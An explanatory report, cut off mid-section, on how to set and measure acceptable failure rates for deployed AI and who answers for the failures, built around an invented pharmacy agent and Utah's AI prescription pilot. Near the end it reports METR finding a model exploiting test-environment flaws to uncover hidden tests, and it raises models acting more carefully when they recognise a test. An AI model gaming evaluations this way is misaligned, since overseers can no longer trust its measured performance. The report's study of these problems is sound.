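# Acceptable Failure Rates and Accountability in AI Deployment

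## Failures, harm and responsibility: the basic terms

Organisations use AI systems to answer customers, read medical scans, drive cars and screen loan applications, and these systems sometimes make mistakes. Whoever deploys one has to decide how often it may fail. The rate cannot be zero. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies study of machine learning in settings where errors can injure people, starts from the premise that every system carries some risk. Someone also has to answer for the failures that remain, which means noticing them, explaining them and remedying the harm. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long treated the acceptable rate of failure as a problem in risk management, while mostly lawyers and moral philosophers have dealt with the question of who is responsible.

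To illustrate the basic terms, this section uses an invented pharmacy chain with 500,000 customers. An AI agent (a program that carries out a task from start to finish without a person approving each step) handles the chain's 10 million prescription renewals a year. The agent gets one renewal in 10,000 wrong, for instance by repeating a dose that no longer suits the customer. One wrong renewal in 100 injures someone, and one injury in 10 is fatal. Pharmacists doing the same work get 3 in 10,000 wrong. All of these numbers are invented and are not estimates of how real pharmacists or agents perform.

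| In one year | AI agent | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Wrong renewals | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Injuries, fatal ones included | 10 | 30 |
| Deaths | 1 | 3 |

The injury and death figures for the pharmacists are also based on the assumption that their mistakes are exactly as dangerous as the agent's. If 3 in 100 of the agent's mistakes injured someone, compared with 1 in 100 of the pharmacists', the agent and the pharmacists would each injure 30 people a year, and the agent's advantage would be gone.

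A real version of this arrangement exists in Utah, where since January 2026 people have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 each, through an AI service called Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), under the pilot's design the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state officials had to waive laws that bar AI programs from handling prescriptions.

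### Developers, deployers and failures

The *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI model or system. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use on real people or tasks. One company can be both, as Doctronic is. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) also uses "deployer", but its nearest term to developer, "provider", is broader. It includes an organisation that has a system developed for it and puts the system into service under its own name, so a pharmacy chain that commissioned an agent and branded it would be both provider and deployer. The roles are even harder to separate with general-purpose models, because firms adapt and reuse one another's systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no standard way to list who depends on whom, or who is responsible where one firm's product meets another's,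 and argues that this weakens accountability further down the supply chain.

A *failure* occurs when the system does not do what its task requires, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Someone therefore has to write down what the task requires before anyone can count failures. In the Utah pilot, the count would depend heavily on those requirements. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

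Excess caution is not a failure if the system's task is to avoid unsafe renewals, and the state's AI office called it "appropriate and welcome". But if the task is to make the same decision as a reviewing physician would, every disagreement is a failure, and disagreements make up about 15% of all cases. There could still be very few plainly wrong renewals, since a physician who asks for a blood test has not shown that the renewal was a mistake. Agreement does not prove that a renewal was right either, because the physician and the AI may both have missed the same thing.

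An *exposure unit* is what failures are counted against, such as a query, a task, a decision, a mile or an hour of operation. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of exposure units. For the pharmacy agent, the unit is one renewal, and the rate is 1,000 divided by 10 million, or one in 10,000. "Per-incident failure rate" means the chance of failure on one occasion of use, which here is the same figure. The same failures can sound more or less serious depending on the unit. The average customer renews 20 times a year, so 1,000 wrong renewals affect about one customer in 500 each year, which sounds much worse than one renewal in 10,000.

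A count of failures means little without a denominator. According to company data reported in Nonalgorithmic, the Utah service received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic does not give the number of renewals reviewed, so the 13 could be a small share or a worrying one. Even with that number, a few hundred renewals would be far too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 3 in 10,000.

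An *incident* is a failure, or a series of connected failures, that causes harm or nearly does. Official definitions differ on whether near harm counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm, while the OECD and the EU AI Act define incidents by harm that has happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. If only actual harm counts, the pharmacy chain has at most ten incidents a year. If near misses also count, it must add every wrong renewal that someone caught just in time, and it will learn of those only if it looks for them.

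Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a faulty update makes the agent double the dose of one drug for 4,000 customers, the incident count might rise by one and the failure count by 4,000. Both counts are defensible, but a reader who sees only the incident count will badly misjudge what happened.

### Risk, and what multiplication leaves out

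*Severity* is how bad the harm is when a failure occurs. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The EU AI Act uses almost the same words. "Combination" leaves the arithmetic open, but safety-critical industries commonly multiply, as Ziosi and colleagues describe:

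$$\text{risk} = \text{probability of harm} \times \text{severity of harm}$$

The probability of harm depends on more than the failure rate. Under the ISO/IEC definition, it depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event then occurs, and how likely people are to avoid or limit the harm. The pharmacy's customers are exposed to the hazard 10 million times a year, once per renewal. The hazardous event, a wrong renewal, occurs once in 10,000 renewals. Of every 100 wrong renewals, 99 injure nobody, because the customer notices an unfamiliar tablet, a doctor catches the dose, or the drug does the customer no harm. The chance of injury is therefore one in a million per renewal, and the chance of death is one in ten million.

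Severity is harder to quantify. Suppose the chain scores a non-fatal injury as 1 and a death as 100. Its nine non-fatal injuries and one death a year then total 109, and the injuries make up about 8% of that. If a death scores 10 instead, the total is 19 and the injuries make up nearly half. The data don't show which score is right, yet the choice could determine where the chain spends its safety budget. Some harms are hard to score at all. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC prepared in support of the AI Act, treats interference with fundamental rights as a harm and states that its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure.

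Multiplication also makes very different situations look alike. The National Academies point out that risk covers both rare catastrophes, such as a reactor meltdown, and frequent harms of moderate severity, such as car crashes. This makes the two easy to compare, but the product alone doesn't show which one a reader is facing. Over ten years, the pharmacy agent might make 1,000 scattered mistakes a year and injure ten people a year. Or it might work perfectly except for one bad update, which corrupts every renewal for about nine hours before someone switches it off. At the chain's volume, that is 10,000 wrong renewals and, at the same rate of 1 injury per 100 mistakes, a hundred injuries, all from a single day. The failure rate and the average number of injuries over the decade are the same in both cases, but a hospital system can absorb ten patients spread over a year much more easily than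 a hundred at once.

Multiple failures caused by a single fault are called *common-cause failures*. They matter in the comparison with the pharmacists, who do not all start making the same mistake at once, because every copy of the agent runs the same software and one fault can affect them all.

An average also hides who gets hurt. If ten of 500,000 customers are injured in a year, the average risk is one in 50,000. But if the agent's mistakes can injure only the 5,000 customers with failing kidneys, their risk is one in 500 and everyone else's is zero. This is one reason a single score is a poor basis for a decision. ISO/IEC ask for a tolerable level that states what is acceptable in both probability and severity.

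*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online vocabulary, separates the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user's. In the pharmacy example, the developer supplies an agent that still sometimes makes errors. The chain might then send every renewal of a blood thinner to a pharmacist, and customers bear the risk that remains after that. A developer's figure for residual risk may therefore be too high or too low for a particular deployer, depending on what safeguards the deployer adds and whether it uses the agent as the developer expected.

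A *risk acceptance criterion* is a rule, fixed in advance, that says how much residual risk may be accepted and on what grounds. The timing matters because a chain that has already paid for the agent can easily call whatever failure rate it observes acceptable. Setting the level is a social judgement as well as a technical one. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to the context and to the current values of society, and the National Academies note that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between commercial and military service. Standards writers are therefore reluctant to name figures. The draft *AI Risk Management* would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels.

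### Who answers

No one can tell from a risk figure, however carefully calculated, who has to deal with an injured customer. Four ideas are easy to confuse here. Suppose the agent renews a full-dose prescription for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail, and she ends up in hospital.

- *Causal responsibility* belongs to whatever helped bring the harm about, which here may include the agent, an out-of-date patient record and the engineer who connected the two.
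- *Moral responsibility* belongs to a person or body that could have known better and acted otherwise, and so deserves blame.
- *Legal liability* is a duty under law to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and it can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy.
- *Accountability* is the obligation to explain what happened to someone entitled to ask, to be judged on the explanation and to bear the consequences.

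In practice, liability can be settled without accountability. For example, an insurer can pay the woman's hospital bill without anyone finding out why the dose was wrong.

Utah shows the same separation. When a physician renews a medicine wrongly, a named, licensed clinician is responsible, a board can discipline her and she has an insurer. Under automated renewal, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Nonalgorithmic summarises, responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state's agreement also frees the company from the usual duty to keep and provide each patient's medical record, which anyone would need to explain a mistake. The company does carry malpractice insurance,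 and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, though the terms of service may make those remedies hard to use.

Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Alan Smith, the physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, has publicly asked who would be liable for a bad refill. He was speaking for himself, but his board had already called for the state's AI prescription pilot to be suspended. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). That is a reasonable answer to concerns about how often renewals go wrong, but it does not settle who is liable when one does.

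In risk management, a *risk owner* has both "the accountability and authority to manage a risk", according to the ISO definition reprinted in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry. The pharmacy's risk would have no owner if only the developer could change the agent and only the chain heard about injuries. An *accountability gap*, of which there are several kinds, exists when harm occurs and no suitable party has to explain it, be judged for it and bear its consequences.

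If only the failure rate mattered, the pharmacy chain should hand the renewals to the agent, which makes a third as many mistakes as the pharmacists. But suppose no one has to find, explain or pay for the ten injuries a year, and an update then raises the agent's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, which is worse than the pharmacists' rate. Yearly injuries rise from ten to forty. Forty hospital admissions among half a million people, many of them already ill, are easy to attribute to bad luck, and little in this arrangement would lead anyone to notice the increase or reverse it. Accountability is not enough on its own either, because a chain could explain and pay for a thousand injuries a year and still have injured a thousand people.

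The claim to test is that a deployment needs both a low failure rate and clear accountability, because neither can replace the other. The claim would be doubtful if competition, professional pride or fear of bad publicity kept failure rates low even when nobody was formally answerable, or if making people answerable had little effect on how carefully they worked.

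## What a failure rate measures and how much testing it takes

The invented pharmacy agent gets one renewal in 10,000 wrong, but the chain could report that rate in several other ways. Suppose each renewal takes the agent 20 steps, such as opening the patient's record, looking up recent blood tests and sending the order to the dispensary. At 20 renewals per customer a year, the same performance looks like this:

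| Exposure unit | Failures |
|---|---|
| One step | 1 in 200,000 |
| One renewal | 1 in 10,000 |
| One customer over a year | about 1 in 500 |
| One customer over ten years | about 1 in 50 |
| The whole chain over a year | 1,000 |

Every row is correct, but a vendor might prefer to quote the first and a patients' group the last. A manager comparing the agent with pharmacists has to use the rate per renewal, since pharmacists do not work through the agent's 20 steps. A customer deciding whether to opt out would want to know the risk over several years. A limit such as "fewer than 1 failure in 100,000" is meaningless without a unit, because this agent meets the limit per step but not per renewal. If the chain picks the unit after seeing the results, it can decide whether the agent passes.

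Engineers often count failures against time instead. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying a standard engineering measure, the mean time between failures, to AI. For the pharmacy agent, it is just under nine hours. If the chain doubled its customers, the figure would halve, although the agent would be no worse at its job. The measure therefore suits a pump that runs at a steady load better than software whose workload changes from month to month.

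### Why incident counts are not rates

A deployer can look up how many tasks its system performed, but public collections of AI incidents usually don't include that number. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but people may also be using them twice as much, or noticing and reporting more of the harm. If incidents rise from 100 to 200 while use grows from 1 million tasks to 4 million, the rate falls by half, from 100 to 50 incidents per million tasks.

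Self-driving cars are the exception, because companies and regulators record both crashes and miles. For hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes. Employers don't have to disclose them, and vendors don't report them.

Even with full records, people would have to agree on what to count. Santoro describes three options for AI in hospitals: every output a model generates, every recommendation to which a clinician responds, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose 3 patients come to harm in 1,000 hospital stays, each with 300 model outputs and 6 AI-assisted decisions. The rate is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 2,000 decisions or 1 in 333 stays. You can't tell from these rates whether the AI caused the harm, since some patients would have come to harm anyway.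 To find out, someone would have to compare these stays with those of similar patients whose clinicians worked without AI.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) sensibly use incident reports to learn what kinds of failure occur, not to calculate failure rates. One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but even a thousand reports alone cannot show how often it does. They also want incident registries to publish how many systems are in use, or how many hours or tool calls those systems have logged.

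The pharmacy chain has the opposite problem. It knows its denominator exactly, but its numerator includes only the wrong renewals that somebody noticed. If staff notice only half of the wrong renewals, the chain will report a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 without knowing that the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

### How small errors add up over a task

Developers often test the steps of a task separately, and step-level results can look much better than the finished work. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and all 20 steps must go right, the chance of success is

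$$0.999^{20} \approx 0.980$$

so about 2% of tasks fail. With 100 steps, nearly 10% fail. If each step succeeds only 99% of the time, 20-step tasks fail 18% of the time.

This calculation assumes that nothing catches errors. If a later check catches nine errors out of ten, the 2% falls to 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A garbled patient record, for example, may cause errors in several steps of the same renewal. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps fail together or not at all, only 0.1% of tasks fail. A step-level rate of 0.1% is therefore compatible with a task-level rate anywhere between 0.1% and 2%, and only tests of whole tasks can narrow that range.

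Clustered errors are a disadvantage when one system checks another. Suppose two agents each get one case in 1,000 wrong, and the second reviews the first. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in a million. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. If the second agent misses a tenth of the first one's errors because it misreads the same records in the same way, both are wrong in one case in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent errors.

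METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's success rate declines as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to complete it, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR runs each agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success against length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

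METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, the length at which METR begins to call its measurements unreliable. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand report from Blockchain.News, puts the 80% horizon at just over three hours, a figure best treated as approximate. On these numbers, a deployer who needs an 80% success rate instead of 50% must limit the model to tasks about a fifth as long.

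Few deployers would accept an 80% success rate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Extending a curve of the same shape through the two Mythos figures puts the 99% horizon at very roughly about four minutes. Extending it to 99.99%, the pharmacy agent's success rate, gives less than a second, which mainly shows that such a curve is of little use for estimating very rare failures.

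The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and a program can score them, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the group's November update, which includes work that is harder to score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Naam makes a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's AI could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A deployer whose work is not software should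 treat the horizons as evidence that longer tasks fail more often, and measure its failure rate on its own tasks.

### What an average success rate leaves out

A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest.

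Two agents can have the same success rate but fail in different ways, and the difference matters to anyone who has to use them. For example, two hypothetical agents both succeed 60% of the time. Agent A has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, while Agent B always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the others.

| | Succeeds at least once in five tries | Succeeds all five times |
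|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 99% | 8% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% |

Researchers call the first measure pass@k, where k is the number of tries, and the second pass^k. Developers who want to show what a model can do tend to use pass@k. Pass^k is closer to what a customer needs, because a customer gets one try and wants to know whether an agent that worked yesterday will work today. The deployer of Agent B can learn which tasks not to give it. Retrying with Agent A helps only if someone can tell which attempt was right. A programmer can often do this by running the code, but it is harder with a prescription, because a wrong one looks much like a correct one.

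In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this and other properties that accuracy leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and changed bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

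The team ran each task five times under the same conditions. It also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task, it asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. From these runs it calculated 12 metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics compare or measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of resources across repeated runs |
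| Robustness (3) | Accuracy when tools fail, when formats change, and when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability (3) | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

A model is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. A model that gives every task 70% confidence and succeeds on 70% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help decide which tasks a person should check.

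Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Most models still performed well when tools failed, yet several did much worse when the team reworded a GAIA task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suspects that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the updated results, says that all the models show a substantial gap between solving a task once and solving it every time.

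The size of that gap is less clear. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version with 14 models, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The team later acknowledged that an earlier preprint had misstated this calculation, so the range is best treated as provisional.

The team scores safety separately:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

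The first term is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The second is the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks, weighted 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall reliability score because averaging could mask rare, severe failures. An agent that deleted a customer's data in one task out of 100 and broke no other rules would score 0.99 for safety. Averaging that with a mediocre consistency score would make the agent look more reliable.

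Scoring safety separately only partly solves the problem. An agent that commits minor violations in 20% of tasks scores 0.95, and so does one that commits severe violations in 5% of them. Any score that multiplies probability by severity has this problem, and reporting the two terms side by side fixes it. A second limitation is that the severity ratings come from another language model, GPT-4o, and human validation is left to future work. By GPT-4o's ratings, recent models break far fewer rules than older ones, and incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

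Agents fail less often than they did two years ago because their accuracy has improved. Rabanser and colleagues use accuracy to describe the rate of failures and reliability to describe their nature, and they deliberately built their metrics so that greater accuracy would not automatically raise them. Progress has been slow mainly in knowing which tasks will fail, and when.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would matter less if accuracy became high enough, but they think autonomous work with high stakes would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy first, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They concede that agents would be fully reliable in about three years on a straight-line projection, but reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Two benchmarks, each run with a single set of supporting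 software, cannot settle that forecast. Their evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that two agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the pharmacy chain tests its agent on a batch of renewals and finds no mistakes. The failure rate is probably low, but how low? Call the true rate p and the number of independent tests n. The chance that every test goes well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening, which means solving

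$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a failure rate above that bound would pass such a test less than one time in 20. This does not mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be below the bound.

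A clean run of 3,000 renewals therefore shows only that the agent fails less than once in 1,000. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, the chain needs 30,000 clean renewals. To show directly that the agent injures fewer than one customer per million renewals, the chain needs 3 million renewals without an injury, which is all the renewals it handles in nearly four months. Showing that the agent causes fewer than one death per 10 million renewals would take three years without a death. A simulation can't reveal injuries to customers, so the chain would have to expose them to the risk to measure it.

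Real deployments often rely on much less testing. In the Utah pilot, physicians review 1,250 requests in each group of medicines before the system works alone. If they found no mistakes, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group would be about 1 in 400. The same arithmetic limits what benchmarks can show about safety. Five runs of 26 τ-bench tasks make 130 runs, so a model that broke no rules in any of them could still have a true violation rate of about 2%. The actual upper bound is higher, because five runs of the same task are not independent tests.

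Requiring zero failures also makes it hard for a good system to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 renewals will average three failures in 30,000, and will have none only 5% of the time. To have an even chance of a clean run, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 43,000. If the chain keeps adjusting the agent and repeating the test until it gets a clean batch, the bound no longer holds, because each repeat is another chance to pass by luck.

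A better test allows for some failures. With three mistakes in 30,000 renewals, the 95% upper bound is 7.75 divided by 30,000, or about 2.6 in 10,000, just below the pharmacists' rate of 3 in 10,000. If the chain had measured its staff equally well, it could reasonably conclude that the agent makes fewer mistakes than they do, but it would still know very little about how dangerous the agent's mistakes are.

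The failures that matter in driving are much rarer, so measuring them takes far more testing. In the abstract of *Driving to Safety* (2016), which Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Kalra and Paddock report that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Even under aggressive assumptions, the fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far.

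About 39,000 people die in US road crashes in a year, during which Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles, or roughly one death per 80 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 240 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is somewhat better takes far more driving, because the difference has to stand out from chance. Over 6 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 75 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer about 60, a gap only just large enough to stand out. A fleet that was 5% safer would have to drive over 100 billion miles. Comparing minor crashes takes much less driving because they are more common, but then someone has to assume that a fleet with fewer minor crashes will also have fewer fatal ones.

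Some failure rate targets are too low to verify by testing. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by the rule of three would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish rates this low for software. Adding a backup program does not solve the problem, because the calculated failure rate then depends on the assumption that the two programs fail independently, and showing that would take just as much testing.

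Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record says about the future. If the chain knows nothing about its agent except that it has handled n renewals correctly, and begins by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, the chance that the next m will also be correct is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

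When m equals n, this probability is about one half, so after 30,000 clean renewals the chain has roughly an even chance of completing another 30,000 without a failure. Greater confidence has to come from something other than the test record, such as knowledge of how the software works or a design that limits what a failure can do.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

An ordinary test records whether an answer was good or bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to a bad answer. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get dangerous instructions. The team, mostly from Anthropic, calls the chance that a query gets a bad answer its *elicitation probability*.

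For most queries this probability is tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few worst. The method estimates it for a small set of queries, takes the ten highest values and extrapolates from them. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that about one query in n exceeds, extreme value theory (the statistics of record highs and lows) suggests that, for large n,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten values. In practice, the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, and once more gives about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. The developer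 has not seen a single harmful answer, yet has good reason to expect one.

The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated queries for each. It extrapolated from between 100 and 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, more often underestimated the risk, which gives a developer false confidence. It did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

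Across all the settings, the predictions for the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because estimating one-in-a-million chances by collecting answers would take millions of them. That calculation leaves out the many other ways a model can word the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment that did collect repeated answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

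Low probabilities can still add up across many queries. The chance of at least one bad answer in n queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of each query. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets it is 63%.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones, that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies, and that the ten worst queries in the test are enough to show how the extremes behave. The team checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from a thousand queries to a billion would be untested. It also studied dangerous instructions and misaligned choices, such as seeking power, rather than ordinary mistakes. The pharmacy chain could apply the method by running each test record many times to find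 patients whose dose the agent only sometimes gets wrong, but it would first have to check that the forecasts work for that kind of error.

### What makes the numbers stop applying

All of these calculations assume that the system in use is the one that was tested. Pan and colleagues argue that whenever a deployer changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow, it must retest whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer be valid. The pharmacy chain handles 30,000 renewals in little more than a day, but if a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each one, a full test takes 1,000 hours of work. If the vendor updated its model every week, running a full test after each update would take that much work every week. A small update often needs only a small test, but a small change to a drug's dosing table can affect every customer who takes it.

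A bad update is a common-cause failure, and its likelihood should be estimated by counting updates rather than renewals, because each update is one chance for it to happen. A year of weekly updates without trouble is 52 clean trials, so by the rule of three, up to 6% of updates could still be bad. To show that bad updates happen no more than once every ten years, the chain would need 30 years of clean updates. The chain would do better to send each update to a few branches first, so that a bad one does less harm.

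Tests can share causes too. If the 30,000 test renewals consist of 300 types of case with 100 near-identical records each, and the agent gets either all or none of each type right, the chain has effectively run only 300 tests, and the upper bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Adding more records of the same types would make the test look more impressive but would not lower the bound.

Changes in use can raise the rate while the software stays the same. Suppose again that the agent's mistakes can injure only customers with failing kidneys. If the chain bought a rival with older customers and the share with failing kidneys doubled, the injury rate would double too. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is a basic obstacle for general-purpose agents. Classical reliability engineering needs an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, but a general-purpose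 agent may encounter any website or instruction. An agent that only renews prescriptions comes much closer to meeting those requirements, which is a reason to give an agent a narrow job.

Adversaries deliberately change the mix of requests a system receives. Someone who wants an opioid renewed improperly can keep rewording the request until one version works, then reuse that version or share it. A weakness that affects one ordinary request in a million can then account for a large share of failures within days. Random testing is a poor way to measure this risk because attackers don't choose their requests at random.

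Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in use, or pass the test without doing the task. METR (2026) found the second problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which in some tasks exploited flaws in the test environment to uncover hidden tests or source code that revealed the answer. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts. Counting them all as successes would have overstated how often the model does the work it is asked to do.

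More tests of the same kind would not fix either problem. If an agent took more care whenever it recognised a test, 3 million clean tests would show only how careful it can be. The pharmacy chain could reduce this risk by having pharmacists check a random sample of live renewals, without signalling to the agent which ones they will check. If they check before the medicines go out, they can also stop any mistakes they find in that sample.

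## How deployers now decide that a failure rate is acceptable

Two kinds of organisation decide how often a deployed AI system may fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) deploy their own models, sometimes to hundreds of millions of people, and a single release decision covers every use. A business like the pharmacy chain deploys someone else's model for one job. It usually can't fix the model, but it knows the job, can estimate the damage a mistake would do and can have a person check the work. Frontier developers' published policies are mostly about catastrophes, while businesses think mostly about time and money.

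### Capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy for preventing catastrophic harm from its models. Most frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*. The developer describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the ability, the developer applies stronger safeguards.

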